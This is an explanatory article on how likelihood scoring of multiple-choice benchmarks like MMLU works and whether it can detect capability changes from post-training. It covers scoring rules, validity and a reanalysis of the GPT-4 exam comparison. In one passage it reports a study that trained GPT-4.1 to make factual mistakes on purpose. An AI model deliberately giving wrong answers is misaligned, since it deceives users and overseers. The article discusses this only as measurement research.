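# Can likelihood-scored multiple-choice benchmarks detect capability changes from post-training?

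## How likelihood scoring of multiple-choice questions works

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This further training is called post-training. It can damage abilities the model already had, so developers check for losses, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its test set has 14,042 four-option questions from 57 subjects. In many papers and model reports, researchers conclude that a model's general abilities are intact when its score after post-training is close to its score before.

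Evaluators often use likelihood scoring to grade multiple-choice questions without having the model write an answer. They give the model the question, measure the probability it assigns to each listed option, and take the most probable option as its answer. Whether this method can detect a change in capability depends on which probabilities it uses and how post-training affects them.

### Tokens and probabilities

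Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The models in Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. At each position in a text, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

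P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

The probability of a string of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt asks what a cook should pour soup into to keep it hot for several hours. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.4, then "vacuum" 0.02, then "flask" 0.5, the string "a vacuum flask" has probability 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.004. These products quickly become very small, so evaluators add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The natural logarithm of 0.004 is −5.52. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable string.

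The probabilities at a position sum to 1. If training makes one opening word more probable, the others must become less probable in total, even if the model's knowledge has not changed.

### The stages of post-training

Developers save a model's weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The checkpoint at the end of initial training is the base model. Post-training of the base model usually consists of some mix of three stages.

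In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good replies and continue next-token training on the replies. They wrap each exchange in a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The trained model gives high probability to openings like those in the replies, perhaps a restatement of the question or a full sentence. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) lists two drawbacks of this imitation: the model trains on text it would not have produced itself, and its existing capabilities erode.

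In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates replies, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded ones more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting checkpoint. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Liquid AI places a preference stage between supervised fine-tuning and a final step that merges models.

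Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no human judge, because software can check the model's answer to a math problem with a known result or run tests on a program it writes. Each attempt gets a single score, regardless of its length. Models trained this way tend to write out extended reasoning before answering.

The reward in this last stage depends on an answer at the end of a text, while likelihood scoring uses the probabilities right after the question. The other two stages also don't teach a model to follow a question with just a letter, unless the training data happen to include exercises of that kind. Post-training could therefore change the score without changing the model's knowledge, or change what the model can do with little effect on the probabilities being scored.

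### Letter scoring

MMLU's original format lists the options in the prompt. The evaluator writes out the question, the four options with the labels A to D, and the word "Answer:", commonly after five solved examples. One run of the model yields the log-probabilities for the next token, and the evaluator compares four of them:

answer = the letter L among A, B, C, D with the highest log P(L | prompt)

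The benchmark score is the share of questions on which this letter matches the key.

Scoring compares only the probabilities of the answer letters and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.20, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.05, the selected answer is B. If each probability is a hundred times smaller because the model would almost certainly begin its reply with "The", the selected answer is still B and the score is the same. This second pattern is expected from a model trained to reply in sentences. Whether its most probable letter matches the answer it would go on to write has to be tested separately.

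*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, puts a space before each label in the list of answer choices. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so the added space makes the token in the list match the one the evaluator later scores. The scoring path is everything between the weights and the score, including the prompt wording, the template and the scored position, and a comparison of two checkpoints depends on all of it.

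Letter scoring also requires the model to match its answer to a label, which is a separate skill from knowing the answer. Gu and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its initial training. Its letter-scored MMLU results stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, although it already scored above chance on the same questions under another scoring method.

### Cloze scoring

That other method is cloze scoring. The prompt holds only the question and "Answer:", and the evaluator appends the text of each option in turn and computes how probable it is. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the computation for an option a with m tokens after a question q:

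1. Join the question and the option, leaving off the option's last token, since nothing after it needs predicting.
2. Run the model once on the joined text. The outputs at the last m positions are its predictions for the m tokens of the option.
3. Convert the logits at those positions into log-probabilities.
4. Pick out the value for each token that the option really contains, and add them up.

In symbols, with t₁ to tₘ for the option's tokens:

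log P(a | q) = log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | q, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The simplest rule picks the option with the highest sum of token log-probabilities. This favors shorter options regardless of the question, because each additional token adds a value that is zero or negative.

Length normalisation divides the sum by the length of the option:

score(a) = log P(a | q) / length(a)

Length can mean tokens, characters or bytes. *Beyond Metrics*, a 2024 comparison of evaluation frameworks, explains that two models can give every string the same probability and still get different per-token scores, because their tokenizers split the strings differently. Measuring length in bytes avoids this.

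The third rule subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question:

score(a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a | u)

Here u is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" alone. The difference is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of question and option, which measures how much more probable the question makes the option. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argued for a version of this rule in *Surface Form Competition*, reasoning that a model spreads its probability over every string that could express an answer. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but the model gives most of the probability for that idea to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. Because of this "surface-form competition", the correct option can lose to a wrong one merely because its wording is rare. Dividing by the wording's ordinary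 probability compensates for that.

An invented case shows how far the rules can part. The question is the one about the soup, and the correct option is B.

| Option | Characters | Probability after the question | Summed log-probability | Per character | Probability after "Answer:" alone | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. a bowl | 6 | 0.02 | **−3.91** | −0.65 | 0.001 | 3.00 |
| B. a vacuum flask | 14 | 0.004 | −5.52 | −0.39 | 0.00001 | **5.99** |
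| C. a saucepan with the lid taken off | 33 | 0.00005 | −9.90 | **−0.30** | 0.000001 | 3.91 |
| D. a paper bag | 11 | 0.0005 | −7.60 | −0.69 | 0.0001 | 1.61 |

The sum picks A because it is short and common. Dividing by the number of characters picks C because most of its later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which makes its average per character high. PMI picks B because the question makes "a vacuum flask" 400 times as probable as it is without the question, compared with 20 times for "a bowl". The same model might well give "a thermos" a probability of 0.24, and so answer correctly if asked to write its own answer, but "a thermos" is not one of the options.

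The average per token also depends on the tokenizer. If every word is one token, C has the highest average (−1.41, compared with −1.84 for B). If the tokenizer instead split "flask" into two tokens, B's average would rise to −1.38 and B would be chosen, even though the probability of every string stayed the same.

Real benchmarks show differences on this scale. Holtzman and colleagues applied the rules to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, without solved examples in the prompt. On three of their benchmarks, three different rules came out ahead (accuracy in per cent):

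| Benchmark | Summed | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | **73.5** | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | **77.2** | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | **58.0** |

Their explanations are plausible, though partly devised after the results were known. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which score well under the plain sum. The wrong endings in HellaSwag are often odd in themselves, so a rule that averages over the words does well. PMI scored best or tied for best on most of their datasets at every model size.

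Their direct test of surface-form competition is less clear-cut than the general result. They reversed the questions in a cause-and-effect benchmark so that the model scored the same string after each option, which removed competition between wordings. If competition had been depressing the plain sum, accuracy should have risen. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed level for one and fell for three, including the largest. The reversed sentences were also less natural, which may have hidden part of the gain. PMI's results are therefore a stronger reason to use it than this test of the cause.

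Cloze scoring leaves the list of options out of the prompt and scores each option separately, so the score for an option such as "none of the above" is meaningless, whatever normalisation is used. A hybrid format lists the options in the prompt and then scores the full text of each one. Biderman and colleagues report that older versions of their software scored MMLU this way.

The choice of format can affect scores more than the choice of model. On the harder part of the ARC science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 50.1% with cloze scoring and 72.4% with letter scoring, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about chance. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, scored 72.4% with cloze scoring and 26.5% with letter scoring on ARC-Easy. They examined that model's outputs and attributed the low score to its failure to follow the letter format, so the 46-point gap should not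 be read as a difference in science knowledge.

Gu and colleagues respond by fixing one normalisation for each benchmark, and by running both letter and cloze scoring and keeping the better result. They chose the normalisations largely by which gave 15 base models the best scores. That is reasonable for comparing base models, but it doesn't show that the same normalisations suit a post-trained checkpoint. PMI compares an option's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:". Post-training can shift both probabilities, so a change in the score may come from either.

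### Generative scoring

The alternative is generative scoring, in which the evaluator sends the question as a prompt, the model writes a reply, an extraction rule finds the answer in it, and the evaluator compares that answer with the key. The evaluator must decide how to choose each token (always the most probable one, or a random draw), when to stop generation, and which patterns in the text count as an answer. For example, a correct reply scores zero if the rule extracts a letter from the last line and the model ends with a friendly remark.

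Biderman and colleagues consider generated text the better guide to performance in use, because people use these models to write. They also warn that without the extraction code and the raw replies, outsiders can hardly tell whether a score reflects correct answers or adherence to the format. Generative scoring therefore has format problems too, but they come from the extraction rule rather than the letter token or the wording of an option.

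### Why evaluators use likelihood scoring

The most obvious reason to use likelihood scoring is that it takes less compute than having the model write out a solution. Letter scoring takes one run of the model per question, and cloze scoring takes at most one per option, plus extra runs for PMI. A written solution can take several thousand runs, one for each token. Likelihood scoring also involves no random sampling, so the same weights and prompt give the same score, with a small exception. Gu and colleagues mention that batch size and hardware affect rounding, which can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied.

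*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,500 three-option questions in graduate mathematics. It stresses that likelihood scoring doesn't require parsing a generated answer. It adds that generated answers can depend on the order of the options, and that ranking the options by likelihood reduces this problem. This is true of cloze scoring, because the prompt doesn't list the options. Order can still matter in letter scoring, where the prompt does list them.

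The most relevant reason to use likelihood scoring when studying post-training is that it works on base models. A base model may continue a question with more questions, leaving no answer for an extraction rule to find, but its probabilities over the options are still available. Likelihood scoring is therefore convenient for evaluating checkpoints before and after post-training with the same procedure, and it may be the only practical choice for a weak base model.

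EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program, runs hundreds of benchmarks under default settings. It reports accuracy as "acc" when answers are scored by summed log-likelihood, and as "acc_norm" when that sum is divided by the answer's length in bytes. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenizers, follows the harness in using unnormalised sums for pairs of sentences, even when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) reports "acc" and "acc_norm" separately because conventions vary by task.

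Work on base models still relies heavily on the method. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared evaluation settings on 26 models of 2 billion parameters in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, looking for scores that rise steadily with training, clearly exceed chance and rank models consistently. Cloze scoring won 76% of its pairwise comparisons with other formats, and letter scoring won 20%. For three larger models, cloze scoring won 61% and letter scoring won 38%. In one example, two defensible settings ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

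Likelihood scoring is also in current use for post-trained models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) makes it the default wherever log-probabilities are available, and uses it for MMLU. Many commercial services do not disclose log-probabilities, so the framework scores those models on generated answers instead, with a rule against pooling the two kinds of score in a comparison. Raimondi and colleagues list both kinds in one results table, with Qwen3-Coder 30B Instruct at 89.4% by likelihood and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 90.9% by generated answers. Because the scoring methods differ, the 1.5-point gap is weak evidence about which model knows more mathematics. Their paper also gives a formula that divides by tokens, while the harness's normalised score divides by bytes, so it is unclear which rule produced the figures.

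Sick and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that had already been through post-training, on questions it had generated itself. Its MMLU score rose 10.2 points, from 37.5% to 47.7%, when measured by likelihood with the harness's task formats. It rose only 1.2 points, from 69.9% to 71.1%, when the model wrote out its reasoning first and software parsed the final answer. The two procedures differ in reasoning as well as scoring, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to either alone.

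Sick and colleagues argue that likelihood scoring rules out better answer formatting as the source of a second model's gains. It does rule out parsing errors, but the gains could still come from practice with the format, since the exercises generated for MMLU were also four-option questions with lettered choices. Results for GPT-NeoX-20B show how much skill with this format can affect scores. However, supervised fine-tuning on the same exercises raised Gemma's likelihood score by only 0.8 points, which suggests that exposure to the format does not fully explain the gains.

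They also checked whether the model had kept its abilities outside the training topics. After training on three topic areas at once, it gained 6.2 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 on Winogrande, a commonsense reasoning test, both scored by likelihood. It lost 4.9 points on MATH-500, where it had to write out its solutions.

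## What counts as a capability change

The same further training raised Gemma 4 E2B's MMLU score far more under likelihood scoring than with written answers. Which gain, if either, measures a change in capability depends on how capability is defined. A retention claim (that a capability is about as strong after post-training as before) can be true under one definition and false under another.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model is an agent. They use "the model" to mean only the function that turns a list of tokens into logits, and they treat the tokenizer, the prompt, the sampling method and any content filter as background conditions. So a test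 can miss a capability because it used the wrong conditions, and evaluators may look for a capability in token probabilities as well as in written text.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small rewordings. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. That test for presence is too coarse to support a claim that a model has retained a capability. If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 40%, it is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the capability still counts as present.

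### Four things a score can track

In its deepest sense, a capability is knowledge or skill held in the weights, which is what the model could show with the best prompt, good examples or a little training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal framework for distinguishing fine-tuning that surfaces an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Similarly, a model that starts failing a question after post-training may have lost the ability, or may only need a different prompt. Because nobody can try every prompt, it is harder to show that an ability is gone than that it is still there.

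A score also depends on how easily evaluators can elicit the ability. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measure this by asking each question in several equivalent wordings. The accessibility of a question, A, is the share of wordings that the model answers correctly. They call the question absent if A is 0, reliable if A is 1 and brittle if it is anywhere between. On MMLU, the median model had 37% brittle questions. The chances of success over k randomly chosen wordings follow from A:

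P(at least one correct) = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

P(all correct) = average of Aᵏ

Suppose one model has A = 1 on half the questions and A = 0 on the rest, while another has A = 0.5 on every question. Both average 50%. Over five wordings, the first model gets 50% of questions right at least once and 50% right every time. The second gets 97% right at least once and 3% right every time. Real models differ in this way too, but less sharply. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had nearly the same average accessibility on MMLU, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points ahead when a model had to answer all five wordings correctly and 9.3 points behind when one correct answer was enough.

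Faghih and colleagues also switched on the built-in reasoning mode of Qwen3 models. MMLU accuracy fell by only 3.0 points on average, yet 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% became less so. The share of questions the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. A small change in average accuracy can therefore hide many changes on individual questions. Switching on reasoning mode doesn't retrain the models, so these shifts can't come from changes in stored knowledge.

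Compliance with the answer format is also separate from reasoning ability. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the base model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 on a set of tasks before fine-tuning. For 167 of them, the scoring software looked for a final line beginning "ANSWER:", which the model did not reliably write. Spot checks found sound reasoning that reached the correct answer. The missing line can't explain the zeros on the other 33 tasks, and spot checks don't show how often the model reasoned correctly, but the score is clearly a poor measure of its reasoning. The paper points out that any gain after fine-tuning would mix three effects: the model learns to write the line, it may reason better when its output has a fixed structure, and it applies the skill the training was meant to teach. To address this, the paper used a language model to extract the base model's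 answers.

Finally, performance in use is how well the model handles the requests people actually send, with its usual prompt and habits. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges to make factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. They tested it on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and a set of expert questions, all with written answers. The trained model often answered briefly and without showing its working, which lowered its scores. When told to reason step by step, it did about as well as the original, so it still had the knowledge, but users who left out that instruction would have got worse answers. Li and colleagues also found a change that none of the three benchmarks covers. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the original model followed the system prompt 72% of the time and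 the trained one 61%.

### Four imaginary models

Real post-training changes several of these things at once. Imagining models that change in only one respect makes it easier to see which changes affect a score.

| What the model learns | Knowledge | Ease of elicitation | Format compliance | Performance in use | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To open every reply with a greeting | Same | Same | Worse if the format is strict | Nearly the same | Same |
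| To answer questions with a letter | Same | Better for listed options | Better | Worse if users want explanations | Higher if the model struggled with letters |
| To refuse medical questions | Same | Worse in medicine | Same | Worse in medicine | Possibly the same |
| Law, while forgetting chemistry | Better in law, worse in chemistry | Follows knowledge | Same | Follows knowledge | Possibly the same |

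The greeting doesn't change the result under letter scoring, because the order of the four letters stays the same. Under cloze scoring, its effect depends on the normalisation. If the greeting takes 99% of the probability at the start of the reply, the log-probability of every option falls by the same 4.61, so the plain sum ranks the options as before. Dividing by length can change the ranking, because the fixed penalty then lowers the score of a long option less than that of a short one.

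The question about keeping soup hot shows the effect. With "flask" split into two tokens, the four-token answer "a vacuum flask" had an average log-probability of −1.38 per token, narrowly beating the seven-token "a saucepan with the lid taken off" at −1.41. After the greeting training, the flask averages −2.53 and the saucepan −2.07, so the model is now scored as wrong, although it has learned nothing false about soup. A 50% probability of a greeting would be enough to reverse the ranking.

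Learning to answer with a letter can also produce a large but shallow gain. Training on the letter format alone might add tens of points for a model like GPT-NeoX-20B, which did far worse with letter scoring than with cloze scoring. The same training could hurt a model on problems where it needs to write out its working, as the short answers from Li and colleagues' model suggest.

The refusing model shows the opposite weakness. A model that declines every medical question still assigns a probability to each answer letter, and if training did not change how it ranks the letters, its score in medicine stays the same. This may suit someone who wants to measure knowledge in the weights, perhaps because a user could undo the refusals, but the score is not a reliable basis for deciding whether to offer the model to clinics.

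An average score is most misleading when a model gets worse at one subject, such as chemistry, and better at another, such as law. Suppose 140 of MMLU's 14,042 questions concern chemistry, and the model falls from 75% correct on them to 25%, the level expected from guessing. It now misses 70 more questions, which lowers the overall score by only 0.5 points. If it also gained 70 questions in law, the overall score would not change. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by defining a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions, rather than equating it with a benchmark's name. It also warns against reading much into one failed question, since ambiguous wording or a parsing error could be responsible.

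### Sensitivity and specificity

Two terms from medical testing, sensitivity and specificity, can describe a benchmark used to compare checkpoints. Sensitivity is the probability that the score changes when the capability has changed by an amount that matters. Specificity is the probability that the score stays the same when only the format, opening words or confidence of the answers has changed. Evaluators should decide before the test how large a difference in score counts as a change.

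A benchmark's sensitivity and specificity depend on the scoring rule as well as the questions. In the greeting example, the question and options stay the same, but the benchmark is specific against greetings when scored by the plain sum and not when scored by the per-token average. Sensitivity also depends on the type of change, since a benchmark can detect changes in knowledge but miss changes in refusals.

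The two numbers together determine how much an unchanged score is worth as evidence of retention:

P(unchanged score | retained) / P(unchanged score | lost) = specificity / (1 − sensitivity)

In a hypothetical example, a developer is 80% confident before testing that a capability survived. If the benchmark has a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3, an unchanged score is about 1.3 times as likely when the capability survived as when it was lost, so it raises the developer's confidence only to 84%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the ratio is 9 and the confidence rises to 97%. A very stable score can be nearly worthless, since a benchmark whose score never moved would have perfect specificity but no sensitivity.

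Capability losses and format effects can also cancel out. If a checkpoint loses five points because it has lost knowledge and gains five because it chooses answer letters more reliably, its score doesn't change. An evaluator who damages a model but keeps its handling of the format constant will therefore overestimate the benchmark's sensitivity. The test has to include the format changes that real post-training causes.

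Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply the same two terms to the content of benchmarks. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each for the level of one demand, such as an ability or a type of knowledge. By their standard, a sensitive benchmark has questions at many levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and a specific benchmark makes few other demands. Many of the benchmarks lacked sensitivity or specificity. A civil service exam intended to test logical reasoning made considerable demands on most of the other scales, and several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

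A narrow range of difficulty matters for retention because a model can lose the ability to solve hard problems and still pass a test of easy ones. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the difficulty level at which it gets half the questions right. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would drop below 40% with no change in its ability. Using the same questions at both checkpoints removes this distortion, but their difficulty still determines which losses the test can detect.

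A benchmark with poor specificity can produce a false finding that looks robust because it appears in every model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found a loss of 3.0 points in commonsense reasoning, present in all 12 of its fine-tuned models. Asking the same 300 questions with a prompt that requested only a letter turned the loss into a gain of 1.7 points, and the paper withdrew the claim. Agreement among the 12 models had not ruled out a scoring error, because all 12 were scored the same way. The letter-only prompt was also unreliable on logic questions, where it lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, so it could not have detected a loss there.

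Researchers can test for specificity directly. *How2Everything* (2026) tested whether its post-trained models had improved at writing how-to instructions or had only learned the format that the judge, another language model, preferred. It applied one post-training recipe to checkpoints from different points in initial training, because format should be about as easy to teach to a weak checkpoint as to a strong one. It also trained on restricted sets of topics, because a gain in format should carry over to topics outside the training set. Both results counted against format as the main explanation.

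### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models, because nobody can observe intelligence or a personality trait directly. Construct validity is their term for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Two parts of it, convergent and discriminant validity, correspond roughly to sensitivity and specificity. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it doesn't track tests of different things.

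Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Of these papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 21.1% required output formats that may themselves be difficult for models. They recommend measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", which includes testing format skills separately. The review is limited because it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside these conferences, and because agreement between reviewers who coded the same paper was moderate.

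Evidence that a benchmark is valid for ranking models may not carry over to comparisons of one model before and after post-training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results from a large public leaderboard and found that a standard statistical method for extracting underlying abilities mostly recovered model size. Large models tend to do better on everything, so benchmarks agree across models of different sizes. Post-training doesn't change a model's size, so benchmarks that agree when ranking a 70-billion-parameter model above a 7-billion-parameter one might disagree about whether either model got worse after fine-tuning. Whether they agree about such changes has to be checked on pairs of checkpoints from before and after post-training.

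### The retention argument

With these distinctions, the usual inference from an unchanged score can be written out in full:

1. The score means the same thing before and after post-training.
2. The option that the model ranks highest reflects the capability in question.
3. That option agrees with the answer the model would write.
4. A change large enough to matter would have moved the average.
5. The average did not move.
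6. Therefore the capability is about as strong as before.

Only step 5 comes from the benchmark result. The rest need evidence of their own.

To test premise 1, evaluators can score both checkpoints using different prompts, templates and normalisations, and check whether the difference between the checkpoints stays the same. They can also train a control checkpoint only on the new format. If its score changes, the score measures something different after training.

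Evaluators can test premise 2 by varying the questions. A model that knows the answer should tend to find it when the options are reworded, reordered or removed, and should do much worse when it sees the options without the question. To test premise 3, evaluators need to have the same checkpoint answer the same questions both ways and count how often the answers match.

Premise 4 is about sensitivity. The most convincing way to test it is to cause a known loss of capability and check whether the score falls. Results by subject and by question also help, as does calculating how large a change must be to be detectable with the number of questions available.

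Not every retention claim needs all four premises. A claim about performance in use needs premise 3, but a claim about knowledge alone doesn't, because knowledge can survive in the weights even if the model's written answers no longer agree with its highest-ranked options. People could settle many disputes over whether a model "got worse" by saying which kind of claim they are making.

### The GPT-4 exam comparison

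The standard example of the argument, now mostly of historical interest, comes from an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, so OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

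The average hides a good deal of movement. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and the typical exam moved by 5.5 points in one direction or the other. OpenAI lists the number of questions in each exam elsewhere in the report, which makes it possible to convert the percentages into questions:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in points | Net change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
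| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 | +8 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 | +3 |
| USNCO 2022 (chemistry olympiad) | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 | +7 |
| MKSAP (medical self-assessment) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.2 | about −34 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 | −4 |

The steepest fall, in microeconomics, amounts to four questions, which could easily be chance. The fall on the medical exam looks modest but is more interesting, because it amounts to about 34 questions. OpenAI's average gives each exam equal weight, so 25 competition problems count as much as 1,080 medical questions. Weighting by the number of questions turns the overall rise of 0.3 points into a fall of about 0.2. The average barely moved either way, so OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable for exam performance as a whole.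 But a stable average isn't evidence that medical knowledge was intact or that chemistry improved. The net changes in the last column are also incomplete, because gains and losses on different questions within an exam cancel out.

OpenAI got this result without likelihood scoring, which matters when people cite it in support of that method. The prompt contained solved questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and a closing sentence that named the correct letter. The model then wrote its own explanation, sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which allows a little randomness. For most exams, software took the letter directly from that text. For others, the model produced the letter in an extra step after the explanation. OpenAI attributed this inconsistency to mismatched code and believed that it made little difference. The exams with the extra step include AP Chemistry and the chemistry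 olympiad, where scores rose sharply, but also AP Biology and AP Environmental Science, where they fell.

Premise 3 was therefore hardly in question, because the scored answers came from written text. The solved examples also gave the base model a pattern to continue, which makes premise 1 more plausible than it would be with the question alone. OpenAI was more cautious about the exams' free-response questions, writing that the two models were difficult to compare fairly because its method probably favored a model trained to follow instructions.

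The report uses letter scoring for its translated versions of MMLU, but not to compare the model before and after RLHF. It also plots the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D on a subset of MMLU, both before and after RLHF. Post-training made those probabilities a much poorer guide to whether an answer was right, so the probabilities that letter scoring relies on changed considerably while the exam average stayed almost the same.

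## Whether the highest-scoring option matches the written answer

Premise 3 of the retention argument is that the option a model ranks highest is also the answer it would write. This premise may fail under letter scoring when a chat model is almost certain to begin its reply with a word such as "The", as in "The correct answer is B".

### The probability of the opening word

A model writes a reply by picking a first token f and continuing from there. The probability that its reply to a prompt x settles on option L is therefore a sum over all possible first tokens:

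P(writes L | x) = Σ_f P(f | x) × P(writes L | x, f)

If a reply that starts with a bare letter sticks to that letter, the sum splits into two parts:

P(writes L | x) = P(L | x) + Σ_(f not a letter) P(f | x) × P(writes L | x, f)

Letter scoring compares the first part, P(L | x), across the four options. The score leaves out the second part, which covers every reply that starts with an opener.

In this invented case, the model almost always opens with "The":

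| First token | Probability | Then writes A | Then writes B | Then writes C | Then writes D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.970 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Other openers | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "A" | 0.006 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "B" | 0.002 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "C" | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "D" | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All replies | 1.000 | 0.0856 | **0.8425** | 0.0408 | 0.0311 |

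Letter scoring picks A, which has 60% of the probability that the letters share. The model writes B in 84% of its replies. (If the software always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, the written answer depends only on what follows "The".)

If the answer letters have a total probability of m, openers hold at most 1 − m, so the top letter is certain to be the most probable written answer only if it leads every other letter by more than 1 − m. If a model gives B a probability of 0.80, A 0.10, and the other two letters 0.08 between them, B leads by 0.70 and openers hold at most 0.02, so B is certain to be the most probable written answer. In the invented case, the lead is only 0.004 and openers hold 0.99, so the letter probabilities are weak evidence of what the model will write.

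If a model starts only 1% of its replies with an answer letter, the relative probabilities of the letters could still rank the options correctly, because the same weights produce those probabilities and the written answer. But the probabilities describe only the replies in which the model answers at once, without the words it would normally write first. A base model that has just read five solved examples, each ending in a letter, will tend to give the letters most of its probability, but after post-training the same comparison may describe only a small minority of replies.

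In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) gave models grade-school math problems, forced each of the 20 most probable first tokens in turn, and let the model complete the solution. The chat version of Google's Gemma4-31B gave the most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003. It solved 96.66% of the problems when starting with the most probable token and 96.63% when starting with the twentieth, so a first token's probability was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy after it. The base version spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the most probable token to 55.30% with the twentieth. Across nine pairings of a post-trained model with a set of problems, the accuracy gap between these two tokens never exceeded 6.3 points, although the most probable token was at least a thousand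 times as probable as the twentieth.

These were math problems with free answers, so they don't show how Gemma would respond to an MMLU question. If it opened its replies there in the same way, the four letters would have a combined probability of at most 0.005. The flat accuracy also doesn't extend to replies that begin with a letter, because a letter commits the model to an answer before it can work through the problem, as it still can after openers such as "First" and "Let".

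Kim and No also explain how reinforcement learning on checkable answers can concentrate probability on one opening word. The algorithm gives every token in an attempt the same credit, including the generic first word. The most common opener appears in more successful attempts than any other, so it gets the most reinforcement. In their training runs, its probability climbed steadily. Comparing the two Gemma versions can't show which stage of post-training caused the difference.

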